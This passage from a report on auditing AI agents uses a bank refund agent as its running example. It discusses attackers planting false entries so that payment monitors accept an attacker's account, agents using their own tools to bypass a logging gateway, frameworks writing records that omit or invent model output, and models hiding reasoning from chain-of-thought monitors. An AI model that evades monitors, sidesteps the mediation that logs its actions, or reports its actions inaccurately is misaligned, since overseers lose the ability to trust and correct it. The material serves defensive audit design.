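A check of a value's source can also make the opposite error and accept a genuine payee who isn't the one the customer meant. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests a guardrail that compares important values with what the user wanted, and it blocks some values that a source check accepts. Agents completed 46.7% of harmless tasks when the guardrail could not ask for confirmation, and 93.3% when it could. The test gave the guardrail the user's true intent, but a bank would have to infer that intent from the conversation. For a payment to a new account, asking the customer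 seems better than relying on either check alone.

### Records that outsiders can write to

An agent's trace contains text from emails, letters and web pages, so outsiders can write part of it. If a rule accepts any entry that looks like account data, an attacker can plant a false entry that makes the rule treat the attacker's account as a known payee. When Kekatos and colleagues tested this weakness, the original rule missed nearly all the fraudulent payments it had caught before.

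They corrected it by tying each value to the lookup that produced it. Under the stricter rule, an account number counts as known only if the account system returned it in response to a request the agent made, so an email that resembles such a response does not count. This restored detection to 70.0% of successful attacks, and the number of harmless runs flagged stayed at 6 of 25. The correction worked for the attacks they tried, but it would not help if an attacker controlled the account system.

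The original rule and the stricter one gave identical results on logs without deliberately falsified entries, so a bank that tested them only on its ordinary records would have no reason to prefer the stricter rule. To see the difference, the bank needs to include falsified entries in the test, and its log must show which lookup each result belongs to.

### Twelve fields for an auditable log

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event in a trace. The table shows how each field applies to the bank's refund agent, with a question the field would help an auditor answer.

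| Field | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | When did this happen, and was the approval still valid? |
| `actor` | Did the agent, an employee or another program do it? |
| `tool` | Which program carried out the request? |
| `action` | Was it a lookup, a refund, a deletion or something else? |
| `object` | Which payment or record did it affect? |
| `recipient` | Who received the money or the data? |
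| `source` | Where did the account number come from? |
| `approval_id` | Which approval covered this refund? |
| `session_id` | Was the payee already known before this conversation? |
| `state_before` | Had the bank already refunded this payment? |
| `state_after` | Did the refund go through? |
| `trust_domain` | Did this information come from the bank's systems or from an outsider? |

The three collections generally record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. They lack times, approval numbers, session numbers, the state before and after an action, and labels showing which information to trust. Most of these should be easy to save when the call runs, but much harder to reconstruct a year later.

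In the banking tests, adding just the payee's account number to the logged events cut false alarms from 11 runs to 6. Replacing one correct monitor with another changed nothing. The contents of a log can therefore matter more than the logic used to check it, so a bank with a limited budget should probably improve its records before buying a more sophisticated checker.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging systems commonly save inputs and outputs but less often save the permissions behind an action. Such a log could contain the whole conversation about the £350 refund without showing whether the agent had authority to pay it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that a trace should also connect each tool's output to the later steps that used it. With that link, an auditor who finds a false entry can identify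 every payment that relied on it.

The twelve fields would still omit some information the bank needs. None of them holds the refund amount, so the approval record has to state it. Otherwise, an approval for £150 could appear to cover a refund of £350. The schema also has no field for the version of the policy in force. If the bank lowers its limit from £200 to £100 in June, an auditor who checks May's refunds against the new limit will wrongly flag some that complied with the old one.

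## How an audit trail is built and protected against tampering

If the hotel disputes the £150 refund a year later, the bank must show which agent issued it, who gave the agent that authority, and what information the agent had. The twelve fields in the previous section help with this, but they lack the refund amount and the policy version. The entry needs both, along with the model version and the permission the agent used.

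### The entry for one refund

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, divide each entry into eight parts. These are the call the model proposed, the guardrail's verdict, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the material the agent drew on, the software versions, and any delegation of authority. An entry for the £150 refund could look like this:

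```
{
  "entry": "E-48213",
  "time": "2026-11-12T10:42:07Z",
  "agent": {
    "id": "refund-agent-7",
    "model": "model-a-2026-10-01",
    "software_hash": "b71c..."
  },
  "requested_by": "customer C-208",
  "authority": {
    "delegated_by": "employee S-114",
    "grant": "G-5520",
    "scope": "card refunds up to 20000 pence",
    "expires": "2026-11-12T18:00:00Z"
  },
  "inputs": {
    "customer_message": "41d0...",
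    "hotel_letter": "e93a...",
    "payment_record": "07fe..."
  },
  "proposed": {
    "tool": "refund",
    "payment": "P-7781",
    "pence": 15000,
    "to": "original card"
  },
  "guardrail": {
    "policy": "refunds, version 12",
    "already_refunded": false,
    "approval": "not required",
    "decision": "allow"
  },
  "result": { "status": "paid", "reference": "R-90417" },
  "previous_hash": "3ac8..."
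}
```

The codes under `inputs` are hashes, which work like fingerprints of documents. If the hotel later produces a letter, the bank can compute its hash and check whether the agent received that exact letter. The `guardrail` part records both the decision and the facts behind it. If the payments database wrongly showed no refund for P-7781, an auditor can tell that the data was wrong, not the rule.

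The bank would record the refund in two linked entries. The guardrail should store its decision before the refund runs, so that a crash cannot leave a refund with no record. The payments system can then add the result as the second entry.

A £350 refund would also need a record of the approval, including the time and the text the approver saw on screen. *Testimony Record* (IETF, 2026), an individual proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, cites a survey of eight widely used agent systems. Several paused for human approval, but none recorded who gave it, so a script that approved everything would leave the same record as a careful supervisor.

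Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because its form varies between models. They also show why separate fields are better than a block of text. In a simulated log with a planted prompt injection, a text search for the relevant guardrail decision returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct. Searching the structured field returned only the correct match. The researchers chose both the incident and the questions, so the search may work less well in real investigations.

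### Nested spans and OpenTelemetry

The traces that developers keep for debugging usually consist of spans. A span records one operation, with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that started it. The spans for the refund form a tree:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent-7
    chat model-a
    execute_tool find_payment
    chat model-a
    execute_tool refund
```

All five spans share a trace number, so an auditor who starts from the refund can find the model call that proposed it and the lookup that came before it.

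The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes common formats for this kind of data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for invoking an agent and executing a tool, among others. If two suppliers use the same names, a bank that buys agents from both can search both sets of records for refunds in the same way.

The field names in OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are not settled yet. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the new name would miss older records. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. A bank that uses them should store the version number with each record.

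Spans are useful for building an audit trail, but they are a poor substitute for one. Debugging systems generally assume that the operator is honest and can edit the logs. Teams also often keep only a sample of their spans to save storage. A sample is enough to measure speed, but it may not include the span for a disputed refund.

### Who should write the entry

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another individual IETF proposal, proposes that the user's system, the agent and the service it calls each record their own part of the interaction. A shared trace number links the records. The service should record the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reports. The agent's own log can still be useful, but an outsider who doubts the agent cannot rely on it as proof.

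The software that runs an agent usually writes the only record of what the agent did. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three had an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other thirteen did not have even that.

Such records can mislead even if nobody means to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three calls in one reply, the software rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and one similar fault, SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model, though each record looked complete. Dai and colleagues found the gaps because they kept a separate log outside the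 agent's software.

For the refund, the guardrail should therefore record the decision and the payments system should record the result. The agent should have no permission to change either entry.

### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so its own hash depends on every entry before it.

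A toy function is enough to show the effect. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the refund in pounds, and keep the last three digits. Starting from 500, three refunds give this chain:

| Entry | Refund | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £150 | 500 | 3,500 + 150 = 3,650 | 650 |
| 2 | £350 | 650 | 4,550 + 350 = 4,900 | 900 |
| 3 | £80 | 900 | 6,300 + 80 = 6,380 | 380 |

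Suppose an employee changes the second refund to £150 to hide the fact that nobody approved it. The hash of entry 2 is now 4,550 + 150 = 4,700, or 700. Entry 3 still contains 900 as the previous hash, so the two hashes no longer match.

The employee can repair the link by changing 900 to 700 in entry 3. The hash of entry 3 then becomes 4,900 + 80 = 4,980, or 980. If there were later entries, the employee would have to update each of them too. The chain is then consistent again, and an auditor can detect the change only if somebody kept the old final hash, 380, where the employee couldn't alter it.

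The toy function would be useless in practice because changing £350 to £1,350 leaves the hash of entry 2 at 900, so the chain would not reveal the extra £1,000. SHA-256 prevents such changes from going undetected, and a real chain hashes the whole entry, not just the amount.

### Trees, signatures and outside timestamps

With a chain alone, an auditor who wants to check one refund may have to work through millions of later entries to reach a trusted hash. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. For four entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄ and a hash function *H*, the bank computes

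*a* = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *b* = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄), root = *H*(*a*, *b*).

To prove that entry 2 belongs to the batch, the bank supplies the entry, *h*₁ and *b*. The auditor computes *h*₂ from the entry, then *a*, then the root, and compares the result with a trusted copy of the root. The auditor doesn't need to read the other three entries, which may concern other customers. The number of hashes in the proof grows very slowly with the number of entries, from two for four entries to ten for a thousand. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

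A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry. The guardrail signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the private key cannot produce a valid replacement. But the bank holds that key, so a signature gives little protection if the bank itself rewrites the log.

The bank can deal with this by regularly sending the latest root to an outside timestamping service. The service signs the root together with the time and returns it. It receives only a hash, so it learns nothing about the refunds. If the bank later changes an old entry, the root will no longer match the one the service signed.

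Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers by tampering with a simulated log at ten positions among its 10,000 events. The table shows the share of attempts that each design detected.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With an outside copy of the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited or deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A second, internally consistent history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

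The chain missed only changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The bottom row matters most in a dispute with the bank, since an organisation that controls its own log can rewrite the entire log.

Their system stores the roots on a public blockchain, where anyone can check them. With events grouped in batches of 100, the projected cost per 100,000 events was $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At one event per second, an intruder could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds of events without detection. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties agree on one in advance. A bank and its supervisor could easily do so. They consider a chain on write-once storage sufficient for purely internal audits. The rules for American brokers, discussed later, also recognise such storage.

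### What recording costs

Recording an event with the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Sealing a batch took up to about 30 milliseconds, but the bank can do this in the background.

Measured delays vary because the systems do different amounts of work. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that its hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding an item to a list in memory, yet one processor core could record about 44,600 events per second. *Auditable Agents* reports a delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a tool that intercepts each call, checks it against a policy and signs the record. These delays are all small next to a model call, which often takes a second or more, so they are a weak reason to leave out tamper evidence.

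### Missing and false entries

A hash chain can reveal tampering only with entries that have already been written. If an agent pays £150 and nothing records the payment, the chain shows no break. It also shows no break if the payment is recorded with a false amount from the start.

Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain can verify even when its records are false. They added one to Aider, a coding agent, and made Aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

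Careful reading does not reliably detect tampering either. In a test with 115 records, each altered in one place, the best of three AI models, allowing for false alarms, noticed 49% of the alterations, while panels of three people noticed 37%.

Comparing the record with a separate log worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between the agent's software and the model, along with every program that ran, and kept this log where the agent's software could not change it. A program then looked for messages that appeared in only the record or only the log. It detected 64 of 66 alterations in previously unseen records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. The test used short coding tasks, but a bank could compare its agent's log with its payments system in the same way.

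The separate log of model traffic does not reveal every falsehood in the agent's record. In another experiment, the software gave the model a false result, which then appeared in both the agent's record and the traffic log. Only the log of programs exposed it, by showing that a test had failed. The bank therefore has reason to compare the agent's log with the actual movement of money, not only with what the model received.

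*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a second source is necessary. Suppose the bank claims that a person approved every refund above £200, and its agent's log contains two such refunds, both approved. The agent may have issued only those two, or it may have issued a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log and its signatures would be identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the log can establish that the claim is true.

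Disproving the claim is easier, because one £350 refund that appears in the payments system but not in a complete list of approvals is enough. If the list of approvals for that hour is lost, the result is "unknown", as with the unrecorded telephone approval in the previous section, and the bank has to explain the failure in its record-keeping.

Both the guardrail and the gateway's log depend on complete mediation, meaning that every tool call passes through the gateway. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested two agent systems with a gateway that authorised and logged tool calls. When the agents' own file, web and command tools stayed switched on, the model used them for the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway. The gateway's log could therefore have been intact and still have contained no record of that action.

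### Identity and delegation

A complete record of payments has limited use if it doesn't show who made them. Suppose the refund agent shares the account `payments-svc` with an overnight program and two employees. The payments system shows four refunds from that account, but the agent's log shows three. The agent may have issued the fourth without logging it, or an employee may have issued it by hand. Zhao describes the same problem with a shared email account and concludes that no one can tell from the records who sent an email.

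A shared account also makes it hard to withdraw the agent's access alone. If the bank changes the password because the agent is misbehaving, it locks out the overnight program as well. Each agent should therefore have its own identity and key. SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* quotes an IETF draft that calls fixed keys for software access "an antipattern for agent identity".

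The agent's identity does not show whose authority it was using, so the bank can use OAuth, a common standard for giving a program limited access without sharing a password. Employee S-114 signs in to an authorisation server and lets the refund agent issue card refunds of up to £200 until six o'clock. The server gives the agent a signed token that contains the employee's identity, the agent's identity, the permitted action, the limit and the expiry time.

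The agent includes the token with each refund request. The payments system checks the signature, the expiry time and the scope, then records the employee and the agent separately. If the refund agent asks a second agent to write to the customer, the second agent should receive a narrower token that allows it to send an email but not move money. An auditor can then trace the email back through both agents to the employee.

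Clicking "approve" in the agent's chat window is weaker evidence because, as with the `confirm_for_deletion` call in the previous section, the record may come from the agent's side alone. In Zhao's example, a chat window records a confirmation for an email, but the authorisation server has no matching permission. The email therefore breaks a policy that requires that permission, though the user may well have wanted to send it. For a £350 refund, the server should issue a permission for that exact payment and amount.

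How soon a revocation takes effect depends on how the payments system checks tokens. If it checks only the signature and expiry time, a token remains valid until it expires, even after the employee withdraws permission. Short token lifetimes limit the damage. The system can also check with the authorisation server before each payment that the permission is still in force. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a separate record for every grant, restriction and withdrawal, so that an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

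### Standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the initiative covers security, identity and how agents from different makers work together. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also planned sessions to hear from the finance, health care and education sectors.

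NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper the same month. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project to show how existing technology could identify agents and control their access. The questions for public comment, as NIST (2026) announced them, also covered auditing and how to stop a party from later denying an action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The centre has since released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page, now invites feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" is the American government's new term for AI.)

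NIST is still consulting on agent identity, so a bank cannot yet buy a product that meets a finished NIST standard for it. Another NIST draft on documenting AI covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems for later. As Zhao points out, the draft therefore has no set place to describe an approval step or the policy that a guardrail enforces.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines OAuth with existing standards for identifying running programs. An IETF working group adopted the draft, and its September 2026 successor requires tamper-evident audit records and lists the minimum fields they must contain. Zhao found that this list includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A bank that recorded only the minimum could prove that its agent had requested a refund, but not who was meant to receive it.

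### Signed payment mandates

If the customer's own shopping agent booked the hotel room, the bank has to establish whether she authorised the £150 charge. A signed payment mandate is meant to provide evidence that she did.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a system, usually called the Agent Payments Protocol, with two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate authorises payment for that purchase. Either kind of mandate can be open, setting limits for a later purchase, or closed, applying to one particular purchase.

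Suppose the customer tells her agent to book a room in York for no more than £160. She signs open mandates that set those limits and authorise a key held by the agent. When the agent finds a room for £150, it uses that key to sign closed mandates for the exact booking and payment. The merchant and the payment provider check the signatures and limits, and receipts record the outcome. If the customer later disputes the charge, the bank can compare the £150 booking with the limits she signed.

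In a dispute, the mandate could show that she authorised the booking, but not that she later cancelled it or understood the cancellation terms. Eco also notes that the protocol does not establish which agent is acting. Visa has a separate protocol for that.

An earlier version of the protocol used different mandates, so older descriptions are out of date. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, has since received the protocol, according to FARIGATE, which makes software to check the mandates. The mandates cover purchases, so the bank's own refund agent would still need tokens and approvals from the bank.

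### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

A tamper-evident log is supposed to be permanent, but data-protection laws such as the European GDPR can require an organisation to delete personal data. Suppose the customer attached a medical letter to explain why she cancelled. If the letter is part of a log entry and the bank deletes it, the entry's hash changes and the chain breaks.

The bank can avoid this by keeping the letter in a separate store and putting only its hash in the chain. When the bank deletes the letter, the hash stays and every link still verifies. Kodathala's gateway works similarly. It encrypts messages and tool results, and an erasure request clears the encrypted content but leaves the log's rows in place. After the deletion, an auditor can still see that a document existed at that point in the log. If the customer has kept her own copy, the auditor can check it against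 the hash, but nobody can recover the letter from the hash alone.

The customer number C-208 in the sample entry at the start of this section identifies a person, so it should be moved to the erasable store and replaced in the permanent log with a random reference. The payment number may need the same treatment, because the bank can use it to find the customer.

Short or predictable content needs extra protection. If the bank hashes only the refund amount, someone could hash every amount from one penny to £200 and instantly find the match. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random value to the amount before hashing, storing that value with the content, and deleting both together.

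Some systems delete data by destroying the key that decrypts it, which is convenient when copies exist in several backups. Bindschaedler and colleagues compute each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so a deleted event key can be recomputed while the batch key exists. Destroying the batch key would also make the other events in the batch unreadable, unless a bank first protected them with new keys. A separate random key for each customer would be more practical for a bank that receives deletion requests from individual customers.

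Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. It may still be possible to link times and reference numbers to a person, and even a bare hash shows that some event took place. The bank may also have a legal duty to keep the amount and the approval for years after it no longer needs the medical letter. It should therefore store the letter separately from the amount and the approval, and set a deletion date for each kind of data before the agent handles its first refund.

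## Experiments on human approval and on the reasons agents give

The log entry for a £350 refund can show which supervisor approved it and what was on the screen, but not whether the supervisor thought about the case. It may also contain the reason the agent gave for proposing the refund, which may have had little influence on the proposal. Experiments with people and with models show how far a bank can rely on the approval and on the stated reason.

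### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated systems and to discount information that contradicts them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names it as a risk that human overseers must keep in mind.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. A supervisor makes an error of commission by approving the £350 because the agent recommended it, even though the customer cancelled too late, and an error of omission by overlooking an earlier refund that the agent did not mention.

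Researchers can measure errors of commission by asking people for their own judgement, showing them wrong advice, and counting how many abandon a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes this measure as a way to separate automation bias from other mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are fairly low, but the participants had formed an opinion before they received the advice, which a supervisor opening an approval request usually hasn't done.

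### How people answer permission prompts

The best figures on approval come from developers who use coding agents, because they answer permission prompts all day. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because that rate would be right if 97% of the commands were harmless.

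Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A supervisor who decides one refund every 30 seconds would reach 50 decisions in 25 minutes.

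Anthropic's automated check, a trained model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it allowed, so adding their review would have raised detection to 89.6%. The comparison included only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the check would have blocked. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. The testers were not working on their own code, and a supervisor who has to answer for a bad refund may be more careful than they were.

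Approval prompts also fail outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### What the reviewer sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better approval prompts help reviewers. Each of 80 volunteers approved or rejected 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

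Each volunteer used one of four screens. The last column of the table applies the median decision times to a bank whose agents propose 1,000 actions an hour.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 5 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 7 |
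| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 11 |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 10 |

The number of reviewers needed is the number of actions per hour multiplied by the seconds each one takes, divided by 3,600. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 actions an hour create 8.3 hours of work every hour, so the bank would need nine people working without breaks. The real number would be higher, because a few difficult cases can make the average time much longer than the median.

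Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the difference from the full log could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the bad requests, although half of all requests were bad. At a bank, bad requests would be much rarer, and reviewers might well pay less attention.

### Asking less often, or differently

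Asking only about risky actions is an obvious way to reduce the workload. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to allow each action. Another saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

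| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided everything | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Decided flagged actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Set standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

Filtering saved time, but people still approved 46% of the unrequested actions they saw. Standing rules did worse because people chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. However, Yan recruited part of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, since the most popular unrequested action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

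If the bank sent 2% of its 1,000 hourly actions to a person, reviewing those 20 actions at 33 seconds each would take 11 minutes. One person could keep up with that, but nobody would review a bad refund that the filter missed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic cases, and the check still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

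There is less evidence on batch review, in which a person decides on several actions together. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Reviewing a plan may encourage more thought, though users can also reject one because they dislike its design. With a batch, the bank's reviewer could see that two harmless-looking refunds of £150 and £120 were going to the same customer, but one careless click would release both.

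The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was a planted test case, and a bank could use the same method to measure its supervisors' attention. The bank could occasionally insert a fictitious refund that breaks a rule and set the payments system to ignore it. If a supervisor catches 18 out of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, so the bank should combine results over months or across a team. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether planted cases also make people more careful.

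Some firms might require a written reason for each approval. The closest evidence is for a stricter method, in which people have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people then rely on the recommendation less. The bank could ask the supervisor to enter the amount owed before seeing the agent's figure. A free-text box for the reason seems less promising, because people can fill it with "as agreed".

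If the bank asks for reasons, it should ask for them on approvals as well as refusals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. A form that requires a reason only for refusals would make approving easier than refusing.

### Reasons are model output

The log records events such as the customer's message, the tool calls and the guardrail's verdicts. If the agent writes "I proposed this refund because the hotel confirmed the cancellation", the log shows that the model produced this sentence, but not that the hotel's confirmation influenced the proposal.

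A supervisor deciding whether to approve an agent's action may rely on the reason the agent gives. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit decisions, warns that a fluent but unfounded reason for refusing a loan can be more persuasive than the correct one.

A model can give reasons after a decision or write out its reasoning while working towards an answer, which is called its chain of thought. To test whether the chain of thought reveals what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

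Those models are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a bank that saved only the final answers would lose most of the acknowledgements. The rates also depend on how they are measured, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

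A bank can't always save a model's chain of thought in readable form. GPT-6 Astra, for example, returned its reasoning encrypted when *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested it. Models also do some of their reasoning without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models meaningless filler text in place of written reasoning. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on one task from 51.0% to 61.7%, so the model must have used the extra processing for work that didn't appear in the text.

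Written reasoning will probably become less informative. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning contained. OpenAI found this reassuring because it makes it harder for models to hide anything. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that some kinds of training increase this control and that better base models can do more without written reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are already weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had anticipated.

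### True reasons that don't help

A reason can be accurate and still mislead the person who acts on it. Suppose the guardrail blocks a £350 refund because nobody has approved it and because the bank has already refunded the payment. If the agent mentions only the missing approval, an employee may get the approval and find that the guardrail blocks the refund again.

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested whether 20 models explained decisions fully enough to show what would reverse them, using rules from software access control and American benefit programmes. In one case, a family could not get public housing because its assets were too high and because it owned a suitable home, but the model mentioned only the assets. Of 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% left out so much that changing the facts they cited would not reverse the decision.

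In cases with several reasons, the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough of them 92% to 99% of the time. Arunkumar still recommends building such explanations from the decision rules. This is easy with a formal guardrail, because a program can list every condition that failed.

### Changing one input and running the decision again

When a model made the decision, the bank can test its stated reason by experiment. Suppose the agent refuses a refund and gives the late cancellation date in the hotel's letter as its reason. The bank changes only that date and runs the case again in a test system that cannot move money. If the agent still refuses just as often, the date probably did not decide the case.

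In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test. One test used a short program that produced random numbers from two inputs named "max" and "min", but the numbers could be higher than "max". The model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the program's output in 26 of 30 responses. The names had misled the model, which made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

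A complete investigation took 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2. A bank could easily afford to investigate 100 disputed refunds a month, but investigating a million routine decisions would cost $1 million to $2 million. Agents with long traces would probably cost more to rerun.

Each version needs many runs because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose an agent approves a case 70% of the time, whatever the letter's date. If the bank runs each version once, the two results will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and the date will seem to matter. Even with 30 runs of each version, chance can plausibly produce a difference of up to about 23 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted an effect as real only if the rate changed by at least 50 points, and as absent if it changed by no more than 15. The test can therefore confirm only reasons that strongly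 affect the decision.

Switching off the randomness would help, but suppliers don't always allow it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 5 doesn't accept the settings for doing so. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) switched it off on small open models, and they repeated their original choice in all 1,264 unedited reruns.

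Rastogi's experiment also shows why the bank should try an irrelevant edit. The models had to choose between candidates and state which fact was missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi added either that fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the profile and asked again. The missing fact had a clearly larger effect than the irrelevant sentence in only one of three sets of tests. In another set, the irrelevant sentence changed more choices when added to the rejected profile than when added to one the model hadn't mentioned. Any edit in a sensitive place can disturb the decision, so the bank should compare the effect of changing the date with that of changing an irrelevant detail, such as the hotel's telephone number.

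The agent can suggest which input to change, but its suggestion also needs testing. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming changes that reversed their own decisions, and that some prompts made the suggestions more convincing but less accurate. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains that the earlier decision can bias the model, so the rerun should take place in a new conversation.

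A successful test applies only while the other inputs stay the same. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns what would have led to approval. By the time she has made the change, she is two years older, and her application may be rejected again. Rerunning the test also requires the original inputs and the same model version. If the bank has deleted the customer's medical letter and kept only its hash, it can no longer test whether the letter affected the decision.

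### Why keep the reasons anyway

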